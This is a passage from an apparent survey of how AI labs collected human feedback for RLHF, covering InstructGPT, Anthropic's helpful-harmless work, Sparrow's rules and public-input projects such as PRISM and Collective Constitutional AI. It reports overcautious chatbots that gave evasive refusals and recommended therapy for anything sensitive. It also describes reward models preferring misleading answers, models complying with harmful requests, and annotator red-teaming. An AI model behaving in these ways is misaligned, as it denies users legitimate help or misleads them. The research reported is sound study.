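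Some disagreement was inherent in the task. In one post, a woman wrote that she dreaded shopping for a wedding dress because she had no mother to go with her, and that her bridal party was hard to organise. One summary covered both worries but wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying in front of her mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. When researchers discussed such comparisons, their agreement reached about 95%, though discussion can produce agreement by persuading people as well as by correcting their mistakes.

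Stiennon and colleagues also tested pooling labels, and found that taking the most common answer from three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If annotators' disagreements with the researchers had been independent, a vote of three would have reached about 81%. The shortfall suggests that some comparisons were hard for everyone, or that annotators shared preferences that the researchers did not, and more votes would not fix either problem. The team still usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. They estimated that doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, but they did not train a reward model on pooled labels to see which use of the money was better.

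Filtering, the other standard remedy, did not help. Low-confidence labels were less useful for training the reward model than confident ones, but removing them made the model worse. Removing labels from annotators who often disagreed with the researchers did not improve it either. Because filtering also shrinks the training set, these results do not show that careless labels are harmless.

In 2019, annotators preferred a Reddit post's first three sentences to its human-written summary 97% of the time, but in 2020 simple copying did poorly on Reddit. On news articles, annotators still preferred the first three sentences. The researchers looked at 20 cases where this preference was clear and found the annotators' explanations reasonable. Thirteen of the human-written summaries left out a key point, often because their writers assumed that readers had seen the headline, and ten contained information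 that was not in the article. Some of the apparent bad judgement in 2019 may therefore have been due to flaws in the human-written summaries.

Annotators preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only from examples. The team had also changed the base model, the selection of posts and parts of the algorithm since 2019, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the way they collected labels. HCI researchers later piloted a different interface for comparing summaries.

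### Screening, rating and ranking

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost anything that customers typed into OpenAI's models. They used it to turn GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, into a family of models called InstructGPT. Some requests were controversial or potentially harmful, so the researchers wanted annotators who would notice this. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI on the strength of a screening test with four parts:

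- Candidates marked which texts were sensitive, and the researchers compared the answers with their own.
- They ranked several outputs for the same prompt, again for comparison with the researchers' rankings.
- They wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two parts and a grade of 6 on the third, but made the final choice subjectively. They used the last question as a substitute for hiring by demographic group, which the law did not allow.

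The screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group from the same companies who had not taken the test. The test selected people for sensitivity and for agreement with the researchers, so it may have worked without making the contractors more alike. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. A reward model trained on the choices of four-fifths of the contractors predicted those of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for those whose choices it was trained on.

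On the rating page, annotators scored an output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether it followed the instruction, made things up, contained violence or gave harmful advice. The researchers had earlier asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped that question because annotators had to speculate about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with more specific questions, such as whether the output would be inappropriate for a customer assistant. They used the ratings to evaluate models and trained the reward model on rankings from a separate page, where annotators put four to nine outputs in order.

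### One ranking, many pairs

An annotator who ranks K replies from best to worst also shows which reply she prefers in each of the K(K − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ranking four replies gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. Judging those 36 pairs separately would mean reading 72 replies instead of nine. Rankings for the roughly 33,000 training prompts produced several hundred thousand pairs.

Pairs taken from a ranking are less useful than the same number of separate judgements. If a labeler misreads the best of nine replies and puts it last, she gets eight pairs wrong. A ranking also hides inconsistency, because she cannot record that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even if she would have made those choices when shown one pair at a time.

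The overlap caused trouble in training. At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset. Each of nine ranked replies then appeared in eight pairs, so the reward model could adjust itself to the same reply eight times in a single pass through the data. It overfitted, which means that it memorised the training replies instead of learning what made them good. The researchers solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, with the average penalty

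−(1 / number of pairs) × sum of ln P(better reply over worse reply)

where P is the Bradley-Terry probability. If the model already scores the four replies at 3, 2, 1 and 0, three pairs have a gap of one point, two have a gap of two and one has a gap of three. The penalties are 0.31, 0.13 and 0.05 respectively, and the average over the six pairs is 0.21. Because of the division, a prompt with nine replies counts as much as a prompt with four. Each of its pairs has a weight of 1/36 instead of 1/6.

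The reward model now needs to process each reply only once, which saves computation, and its accuracy on new data improved considerably. Because the improvement came from handling the rankings properly, it does not show that rankings are better than separate comparisons or ratings. Others later tested that question with annotators.

### Two orders of priority

Annotators had to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness against each other. OpenAI told them to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in most tasks during the final evaluations. If a user asked for a persuasive article claiming that a safe vaccine causes an illness, annotators following the training instructions would prefer a reply that did this well, while those following the evaluation instructions would prefer one that refused or corrected the claim.

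Ouyang and colleagues say they cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness than about helpfulness, but training for those qualities would have raised difficult questions about when a model should refuse. Different applications carry different risks, and a model that learns to refuse may also turn down innocent requests. Their results are consistent with the labeling instructions used for training. In most cases InstructGPT did what users asked even when it could cause harm, and it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to. They did not train a second model on labels collected with the priorities reversed, so it is unknown how much of this behaviour comes from the instructions.

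### What OpenAI took from crowdsourcing

OpenAI's projects used some of the earlier methods and left out others:

| Method | Summaries, 2019 | Summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items with reference answers | Hidden among the real tasks | In paid training | In the screening test |
| A task that makes people think about the text before judging | None reported | Written interpretation of each summary | None reported |
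| Several labels per training item | For 5% of items | Usually one label | Mostly one label |
| Weighting votes by reliability | No, but poor annotators removed | No, but poor annotators dismissed | No, but annotators screened |
| Separate find, fix and verify stages | Similar questions proposed | No | No |

The written interpretations of 2020 resemble the keywords that Kittur and colleagues asked for, since both make a person process a text before judging it. Neither summarization paper cites any of the three crowdsourcing studies, so OpenAI's researchers may have arrived at the idea independently. They did little pooling because of cost, as both later papers say. They also moved away from the anonymous crowd for which the earlier methods had been designed. With a small team in a chat room, a researcher can explain a mistake to the person who made it instead of relying on other people's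 answers to override it. The drawback is that, as Snow and colleagues had pointed out, a few people's biases do not cancel out as well as those of many. Close contact with the researchers can also pass on the researchers' own biases.

None of the three projects reports an experiment comparing interface designs, although OpenAI researchers had called in 2019 for social scientists to join AI safety work. The closest is the decision to stop using 1-to-10 ratings, which was based on early trials that the paper describes only briefly. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the gap and called for research on "the exact effect of different instruction sets and interface designs" on the labels and the model's behaviour.

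InstructGPT's hedging was also a candidate for such a study. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. The researchers suspected that it hedged partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. Testing this would have required new rankings made without that instruction, a second reward model and a second training run. The computing was affordable, since the final training of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. The new rankings would probably have been harder to pay for.

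## The chat labelling screens of Anthropic and DeepMind in 2022

In 2022 two of OpenAI's rivals collected feedback on whole conversations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, asked annotators for one overall choice between two replies. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, split the judgement for its Sparrow chatbot, asking some annotators to pick the best reply and others to say whether the chatbot had broken a particular rule.

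### Two replies at every turn

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe Anthropic's method. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules, so they chose chat, a task that felt familiar. An annotator typed a message and saw two possible replies, from the same model or from two different ones. She picked one to add to the conversation, then wrote her next message. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

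Annotators answered on a scale that, according to Lambert, had eight levels and no option for a tie. The instructions told them to choose a button near the middle if the replies were equally good or bad. Bai and colleagues then discarded every comparison with the weakest level of preference and gave the rest equal weight, so the scale served only as a filter. Such filtering had not helped OpenAI's summarization team. Shi classes the display as plain side-by-side text, with no interactive features to help annotators compare the replies.

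The task had two versions. For helpfulness, annotators asked for help with anything that could be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, they deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming), for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic first collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. It later used improved models to collect another 74,000 for helpfulness and 2,000 for red-teaming.

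In the last phase, the researchers deployed newly trained models to annotators about once a week. To test whether this helped, they trained one chatbot on 44,000 comparisons of the earliest model's replies and another, with otherwise identical settings, on the same number drawn equally from early, middle and late models. Annotators clearly preferred the chatbot trained on the mixture. This is evidence from a trained model, the fourth level of the ladder, that it matters which replies annotators see. However, the annotators had also changed over the project and had probably improved. Better replies were also harder to tell apart, and the reward model's accuracy in predicting annotators' choices fell from 74% for the earliest model's replies to 67% for the latest.

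### Who judged, and by what standard

Anthropic began with workers in the United States who held Mechanical Turk's "Master" qualification. About 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept the workers whose writing was sophisticated and varied, guessing that good writers would also judge replies well. They hired others through Upwork, which gave them a regular group of about 30.

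Anthropic's researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They aimed to test a training method rather than settle how an assistant should behave. They also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. However, a few workers did most of the work.

Annotators received guidance on helpfulness. One page of their instructions used the example of a user asking what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. It described "$317" as a terrible reply, because the model could not know the price, and rated an honest rough estimate above simply replying "I can't help". The researchers also discussed difficult cases with their regular annotators on Slack. Even so, annotators often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work.

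On a sample of about 320 comparisons, researchers and annotators agreed about 63% of the time. Adjusted for chance, agreement was 0.26, compared with 0.54 in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project. Bai and colleagues suspect the sample was unusually hard, because the reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set. Their largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the annotators did, perhaps because individual errors partly cancelled out in training.

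The researchers had reasons not to select annotators by their agreement scores. When annotators reviewed each other's conversations, those who often raised difficult topics tended to score lower, because the replies were harder to choose between. Dismissing people with low scores would have removed some of the most useful conversations.

### Choosing the worse reply

When there are only two replies, picking the more harmful one also identifies the less harmful one, so each comparison still trained the reward model to score the less harmful reply higher. The conversation then continued from the reply that the annotator had picked. For example, if she asked for help with a robbery, and one reply refused while the other suggested a time of day, she would pick the suggestion. From then on, she would be comparing replies from a model that had already begun to help.

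Bai and colleagues wanted annotators to explore fully how badly the model could behave, which suited their other research on harmful behaviour. They also found in early trials that some annotators got confused and made mistakes when they had to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the least harmful reply.

Many of the chatbots from an earlier stage of the project were evasive. They gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. A model can score very well on red-teaming prompts by learning to recognise harmful requests and reply "I can't answer that", which is easier than learning to be helpful.

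Anthropic's researchers believe that asking workers to choose the more harmful reply added to the problem. They wanted the chatbot to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. But beyond the first turn, their data contained hardly any sophisticated replies to harmful requests, so it showed the model what to avoid but not what to do instead.

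Their measurements fit part of this account. The chatbot's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the red-teaming data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. This suggests too much training on harmlessness but does not isolate the effect of having annotators choose the worse reply. Annotators choosing the better reply could also favour a blunt refusal if they considered it the least harmful option.

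Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, which required no change to the screen. They also advised others to collect data in which annotators mainly choose the better reply, and planned to do so themselves with clearer instructions. Their explanation is plausible, and they watched the problem develop, but they did not test it directly by training two chatbots on data that differed only in which reply continued the conversation.

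### Sparrow's rules

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, took a different approach with Sparrow, which answered factual questions and could search the web. They broke down three broad aims, that Sparrow should be helpful, correct and harmless, into 23 rules. These included "Do not make statements which are threatening", "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not pretend to have a human identity". To write them, they drew on published work about harmful language, advice from a legal expert and the faults of their own early model. They kept each rule short enough for an annotator to understand without reading the others.

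The annotators lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had a university degree. Before starting, they worked through five to ten practice items and saw the correct answer to each with an explanation. For the main judging tasks, the researchers used data only from people who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks.

Judgements about rules came mainly from a task called adversarial probing:

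1. The screen shows the annotator one rule and asks her to steer a reasonable conversation towards breaking it.
2. She chats with the model.
3. She says whether it broke the rule, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow" with "unsure" in the middle.
4. The researchers reduce her answer to "break" or "follow" and discard it if she was unsure.

DeepMind used these and some other conversations to train a rule model. Its input is a conversation and the text of a rule, so one model can estimate the probability that Sparrow broke any of the 23 rules.

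DeepMind collected preferences in a separate task. Annotators read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several ways to continue it. There were usually four options, two of which normally came with an excerpt from a web page as evidence. Annotators also said whether the reply needed a web search, and then answered two questions about each option, such as whether it was plausible. Comparing four replies therefore took ten answers, including the choice itself, while a comparison in Anthropic's task took one.

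The two laboratories also differed in who wrote the user's side of the conversation:

| | Anthropic | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Overall choice | The more helpful of two replies | The best of several replies, usually four |
| Question about harm | Which reply is more harmful? | Did the model break this rule? |
| Who wrote the user's messages | The annotator | A model in the preference task, the annotator in probing |
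| Training for annotators | Written instructions and online chat | Practice items with correct answers, then checks |

Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies, since they may favour a model that flatters them. Anthropic's annotators always judged replies to their own prompts. In Sparrow's preference task, annotators judged answers to questions they had not asked. In its probing task, they judged whether their own attacks had succeeded, which could introduce a different bias.

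During training, Sparrow's reward for a reply was

preference score + average rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting

after the researchers had put the preference and rule scores on a common scale.

### What the rules changed

Under adversarial probing, the finished Sparrow broke the target rule in 8% of conversations, less often than versions guided only by a written prompt, and annotators also preferred its answers. When the researchers trained a version on preference scores alone, annotators liked its replies much more than the original model's, but it broke more rules. Adding the rule scores reduced violations. Annotators choosing the reply they preferred had therefore overlooked, or even favoured, some of the behaviour that the rules prohibited. The comparison does not show that asking about each rule works better than asking one general question about harm, because the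 version trained on preferences alone used no harm judgements.

The training did not improve Sparrow's performance on the rules about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest three reasons. Sparrow often found web pages that seemed to support a bad answer, and the researchers had collected less data on some rules to protect annotators. Many of the people who judged preferences had never done the rule tasks, so they may have unknowingly chosen replies that broke a rule. If so, dividing the work between different people made the preference score and the rule score conflict.

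Glaese and colleagues compared general and specific questions in a separate experiment. They collected 1,078 conversations with an earlier model. In about half, annotators tried to make the model break one specific rule. In the rest, they tried to make it break a general rule against harmful statements, and their instructions listed the specific rules as examples. Other annotators then judged all the conversations against every rule.

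Annotators who targeted a specific rule were more likely to get the model to break it. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which the other annotators rarely seemed to think of even though it was on their list. Researchers can therefore name a rule on the screen to direct annotators to failures that existing data rarely covers.

Annotators also agreed more about specific rules. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

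alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. It was 0.37 when annotators judged whether a conversation broke the general rule, and 0.53 when the researchers combined the answers about specific rules into a single verdict on whether the model had broken any of them. Combining the answers may explain part of the increase. No annotator judged more than five rules per conversation, so each combined verdict probably drew on several people, while a verdict on the general rule came from one.

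The researchers then trained two models to detect whether a conversation broke any rule. One was given the text of each rule and scored the conversation against it separately, while the other gave the conversation a single overall score. They measured the chance that a model would score a randomly chosen conversation that broke a rule as worse than a randomly chosen one that didn't. This was 85% for the model given the rules and 77% for the other. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%.

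This difference between the trained models is not a clean test of the interface. Both models learned from the same answers about specific rules, so the comparison shows the value of keeping those answers separate in training, but not what would have happened if annotators had answered only the general question. The researchers also trained the two models with different methods. They did not train one chatbot on general judgements and another on specific ones, so the effect on a chatbot's behaviour is unknown.

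### One overall choice or many separate answers

An overall choice can reflect qualities that nobody thought to list. In at least 19 (about 3%) of the conversations that targeted the general harm rule, annotators found harms that none of the specific rules covered, involving hazardous information and misinformation. An annotator using her own judgement can penalise such a reply the first time she sees it, without waiting for someone to add a rule.

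An overall choice does not record the annotator's reason for making it. If a reply is well written but wrong, choosing it may reward the error along with the writing. Anthropic's reward model made three confident mistakes on a separate test set, each time scoring a sophisticated but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. One of the misleading answers was an account of American presidential elections with subtle errors. A separate question about accuracy would at least make annotators consider whether a reply is correct, though they may still miss subtle errors.

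Separate answers have to be combined, and someone must decide how much each one counts. To choose among several finished replies, Sparrow scored each one partly by the geometric mean of its probabilities of following each rule. If the probability is 95% for each of 23 rules and one then drops to 5%, the mean falls from 0.95 to 0.84, whether that rule forbids threats or needless repetition. Glaese and colleagues count it as an advantage that engineers can change such weights later without collecting new judgements. A single overall choice does not allow this, because the annotator has already weighed the criteria.

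Anthropic had also split the judgement, but into only two parts, helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators judged each in a separate task, so the researchers had to set the balance between them through the mixture of training data. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, because the more helpful reply to a harmful request is often the more harmful one. Larger models were more robust to changes in the mixture. OpenAI had instead told InstructGPT's annotators which aim to put first. All three laboratories set the priorities, but only OpenAI's annotators had to apply them to each reply.

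Rules also take more work to apply. Judging every conversation against every rule was practical for an experiment but was not Sparrow's normal procedure. Glaese and colleagues limited annotators to five rules at a time because people cannot keep many in mind. They expected to need a new design for hundreds or thousands of rules, and suggested experiments with people to learn how specific the rules should be.

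Both methods miss some harms. A chatbot could follow the rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. An annotator who sees one conversation at a time cannot notice this. Training with reinforcement learning raised a measure of stereotyping from 0.05 to 0.10 on one set of questions that did not give enough information for an answer. On this measure, 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. Much of the increase seems to have come about because the trained model answered that it did not know less often.

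Asking about specific harms also affects the people who answer. Annotators could avoid upsetting work by switching to the helpfulness task at Anthropic or skipping a rule without penalty at DeepMind. In 2.3% of DeepMind's survey responses after probing, and 6.2% after judging existing conversations, annotators said the work had a worse effect on their well-being than similar work without harmful language. People judging existing conversations had to read the text before they could decide to skip it. Some people who did the probing felt bad about what they had typed, so DeepMind added to the instructions that it knew the conversations might not reflect their real beliefs.

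DeepMind's researchers drew on HCI, citing studies of content moderators' well-being and of public participation in designing algorithms. They also wrote that finding out whether their methods help people supervise chatbots is partly a job for HCI and cognitive science. Bai and colleagues cited no papers from HCI conferences.

### What came after

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, used feedback from an AI model instead of human judgements to make models harmless. The researchers first trained the models on human judgements of helpfulness alone. People still chose the more helpful reply, but the main method no longer depended on their choosing the more harmful one. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness.

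In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can apply the designers' own standards to new cases, provide independent evidence about something such as harm, or decide on behalf of the public. Coyne thinks that both Anthropic and DeepMind treated annotators mainly as sources of evidence, and objects that Anthropic's discussions with annotators on Slack mixed the researchers' views into that evidence. DeepMind is a less convincing example, because it wrote the rules itself and trained annotators on items with correct answers. By Coyne's own criteria, this suggests that its annotators were applying the designers' standards.

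Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions, as DeepMind did, but also choosing the annotators and instructions to suit each one. People with medical knowledge could then judge whether a medical answer is true, while a representative sample of the public could judge whether a joke is offensive.

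## Annotator disagreement and public input

The laboratories mostly treated disagreement between annotators as a fault, and tried to reduce it with screening, training and closer contact. Some crowdsourcing researchers had argued that disagreement can be informative. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) rejected the "antiquated ideal of a single correct truth" for tasks that require people to interpret meaning. They proposed asking a crowd and recording the range of reasonable interpretations.

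In one of their group's tasks, workers read the sentence "ERYTHROMYCIN failure in the treatment of SYPHILIS in a pregnant woman" and ticked the relations it expressed between the drug and the disease. A worker could defend ticking "treats", since the sentence describes a treatment, or "contraindicates", since the treatment failed. Two careful workers could therefore disagree, either because the sentence is ambiguous or because the options overlap.

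Their method, CrowdTruth, keeps a score for every answer instead of picking a winner. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, give the example of ten workers who each typed keywords for a sound:

| Keyword | Workers who typed it | CrowdTruth score | Kept by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 5 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Dog barking | 3 | 0.47 | No |
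| Walking | 2 | 0.32 | No |
| Echo | 1 | 0.16 | No |
| Loud | 1 | 0.16 | No |

Each label's score is the number of workers who gave it, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared counts (about 6.3 here). Majority vote keeps "animal" and discards the more informative "dog barking".

The researchers compared CrowdTruth with majority vote on four tasks. For the medical sentences, CrowdTruth found 96% of the correct relations and majority vote found 78%, but a larger share of the relations that majority vote accepted were correct (92%, compared with 86% for CrowdTruth). When workers highlighted the words in a news sentence that described events, CrowdTruth found 93% of those words and majority vote found only 38%.

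The test favoured CrowdTruth somewhat because the researchers reported its results at the cut-off score that worked best on the same data. One of them also settled each case where the crowd and experts disagreed. When they used the experts' labels alone as the standard, the two methods did about equally well on the medical sentences. The evidence for CrowdTruth is therefore strongest for open-ended tasks with many acceptable answers, which do not include choosing between two chatbot replies.

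CrowdTruth also removes workers who constantly disagree with the others, on the assumption that they are careless. That is reasonable if disagreement comes from ambiguous items, which divide everyone occasionally. But someone who finds certain jokes offensive when most people do not will disagree on every such joke, and the method could mistake her for a spammer.

### How a 60 to 40 split becomes unanimous

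Suppose 100 annotators compare two replies to a request for a joke about religion. Reply A tells a mild joke and reply B politely declines. Sixty annotators prefer A and 40 prefer B. If the researchers store only the majority's choice, the training record is "A is better", just as it would be if all 100 had agreed.

A reward model trained on all 100 votes would learn a gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.4 points, and predict that 60% of people prefer A. For a reward model trained on the single label, the penalty keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.51 at a gap of 0.4 to 0.05 at a gap of 3, where the model predicts that 95% of people prefer A. Only its other training examples and limits on how long it trains keep the gap small.

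Keeping all the votes corrects the reward model but may barely change the chatbot. In the second step of RLHF, the optimal solution multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A over B by e^(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference between their reward scores and λ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often and λ is 0.1, a gap of 0.4 makes the trained chatbot write A about 98% of the time. The 40 annotators who preferred B almost never get it, even though the reward model recorded their votes correctly. If the same people are in the minority on most questions about religion, they will rarely get the answers they prefer on most of those questions.

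### A jury of predicted annotators

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) started from this problem of recurring minorities. They worked on software that detects toxic online comments, and argued that developers need to know who the disagreeing annotators are as well as how many there are. Their system has the developer choose whose opinions should count.

The researchers used an existing dataset in which 17,280 people had rated 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five ratings per comment. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", annotators disagreed 36% of the time. The dataset also recorded each annotator's gender, race, age, education, political affiliation and other characteristics.

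Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate a comment that nobody had rated. It works like a film recommendation system, combining numerical representations of the comment, the annotator, and the groups she belongs to. The group data help when she has rated few comments, and the individual data let the prediction differ from what is typical of her groups.

A developer then uses the model as follows:

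1. She fills the 12 seats of a jury by describing who should sit in each, for example a Black woman or a political conservative.
2. The program draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts each one's rating of the comment and averages the 12 ratings.
3. It repeats this with 100 different juries that fit the description, and takes the median of their averages as the verdict. A verdict of 1 or more counts as toxic.

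The screen shows how the 100 juries' verdicts vary, and the developer can open any juror's record to see how that person rated other comments. She can also ask for the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict. A short program can adapt the jury to the comment, for instance by adding women when the comment is about women.

The jury model's predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment. For Black annotators, the standard classifier's error rose to 1.12 points, while the jury model's was 0.65. A version of the jury model given annotators' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about the individual. This means that members of the same group often disagree, which is awkward for a tool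 whose users mainly choose jurors by group. To avoid treating a group as having one opinion, the researchers modelled individuals and displayed the variation between juries.

They then asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord, to each compose a jury for an imaginary social network, and were able to analyse 16 of these juries. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original dataset and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. On average, a jury reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. The reversed decisions tended to be about comments that had divided the original annotators.

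The moderators' choices changed the outcomes, but there is no agreed standard for judging whether the new outcomes were better. The comparison also changed both the make-up of the jury and the model that made the predictions, so some decisions might have flipped even with a jury that matched the original dataset.

Jury Learning changes the developer's interface but leaves the annotator's almost unchanged. It requires only a short survey of the annotators about themselves and a dataset that keeps their answers separate. The preference datasets described so far would have been a poor fit because OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison, so it could rarely see whether two people disagreed about the same pair. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research published at seven leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and describe a "consensus trap" in which researchers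 still treat human disagreement as technical noise.

### More people, and more varied replies

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected chatbot feedback and linked each rating to a pseudonymous profile of the person who gave it. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples that matched the census populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants first completed a survey about their background, their experience with chatbots and how they wanted chatbots to behave. They then held conversations with chatbots, many of them on controversial subjects, and rated competing replies with a slider.

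PRISM's researchers deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good, so participants applied their own standards, whereas OpenAI's annotators had learned the researchers' standard. PRISM's slider also records how much better one reply is than another, which a click on the preferred reply cannot. However, good annotators can use the same scale differently, which is partly why OpenAI dropped its 1-to-10 ratings in 2019. Linking each rating to a person helps, because a researcher can compare one person's ratings with each other instead of with someone else's.

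Kirk and colleagues used their PRISM dataset in three case studies to argue that it matters who gives the feedback. They released the dataset for other researchers to use, and it was not part of a change to any company's chatbot.

A varied group of annotators can still produce uniform data if the replies they choose between are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 leading language models. An annotator who wants a more traditional answer, for example, cannot express this by choosing between two equally secular ones. The paper also found that training methods learned varied preferences much better when the model was prompted to make its candidate replies differ from one another. Changing what annotators see in this way costs far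 less than recruiting another thousand people.

### Voting on principles

People can also give input on the rules instead of the replies. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges replies by a list of principles, which the company had written itself. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public to write such a list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the project.

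About 1,000 Americans took part through Polis, an online voting tool. Participants saw short statements about how an AI system should behave, one at a time, and voted to agree, disagree or pass. They could add statements for others to vote on but could not reply to existing ones, which kept arguments from displacing the voting. The researchers used the votes to select statements, grouped similar ones by hand and rewrote them as a constitution, a set of principles for the model to apply. They then trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's.

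The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, and the two models did about equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. This is evidence from trained models, at the fourth level of the ladder, that public input can change behaviour without an obvious loss of quality. But the experiment compared two sets of principles, not Polis with another way of collecting them. The effect of any single principle is also hard to trace. *C3AI* (2025) points out that researchers had yet to investigate how far a model follows a particular principle in its constitution.

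The public's model was an experiment, but the project had a small influence on a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research, about respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The company therefore adopted only one idea from the public's list.

Polis doesn't solve the problem of minority views either. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the results a step towards more democratic alignment, but notes that principles chosen by most participants would govern everyone else. A person whose statement most others reject has as little influence on the constitution as the 40 annotators had in the joke example.

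### OpenAI's rankings and reasons

OpenAI publishes its intended rules for its models in the Model Spec. In *Collective alignment* (2025), the company compared this document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Few people would read the whole document, so participants reacted to examples. Each saw 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, with four replies to each. The researchers generated most of the replies to represent different opinions. Participants ranked the replies, explained their choice, and rated criteria that OpenAI had written. They could also add their own criteria.

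An AI model then ranked the same replies using the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because the model had been trained on data about human preferences. That training, rather than a match between the Model Spec and participants' views, may explain part of the agreement.

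The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, an AI model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but this approach would not scale to a million participants because a researcher has to read the responses.

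OpenAI then reviewed all the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, citing concerns the survey could not measure, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation. OpenAI did not check with participants whether the proposed rules reflected what they had meant.

Public input changed OpenAI's Model Spec, but the effect of those changes on the chatbot is uncertain. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead and that training may lag behind it. The company did not report training a model with and without the changes.

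Mitchell Gordon, who was first author on *Jury Learning*, was a core contributor to this project, so an HCI researcher brought his interest in disagreement directly into a laboratory. He also worked on the resulting dataset, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which uses the criteria from the same survey to record why people preferred one reply to another. For each request, participants rated six prepared criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could write and rate others. After cleaning, the dataset held 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

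The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the chatbot should avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another was that it should include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are compatible, and for this request it included neither of those two. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

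Combining the full list into one score also involves a choice about whose opinion counts. If a reply meets a criterion, it earns

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

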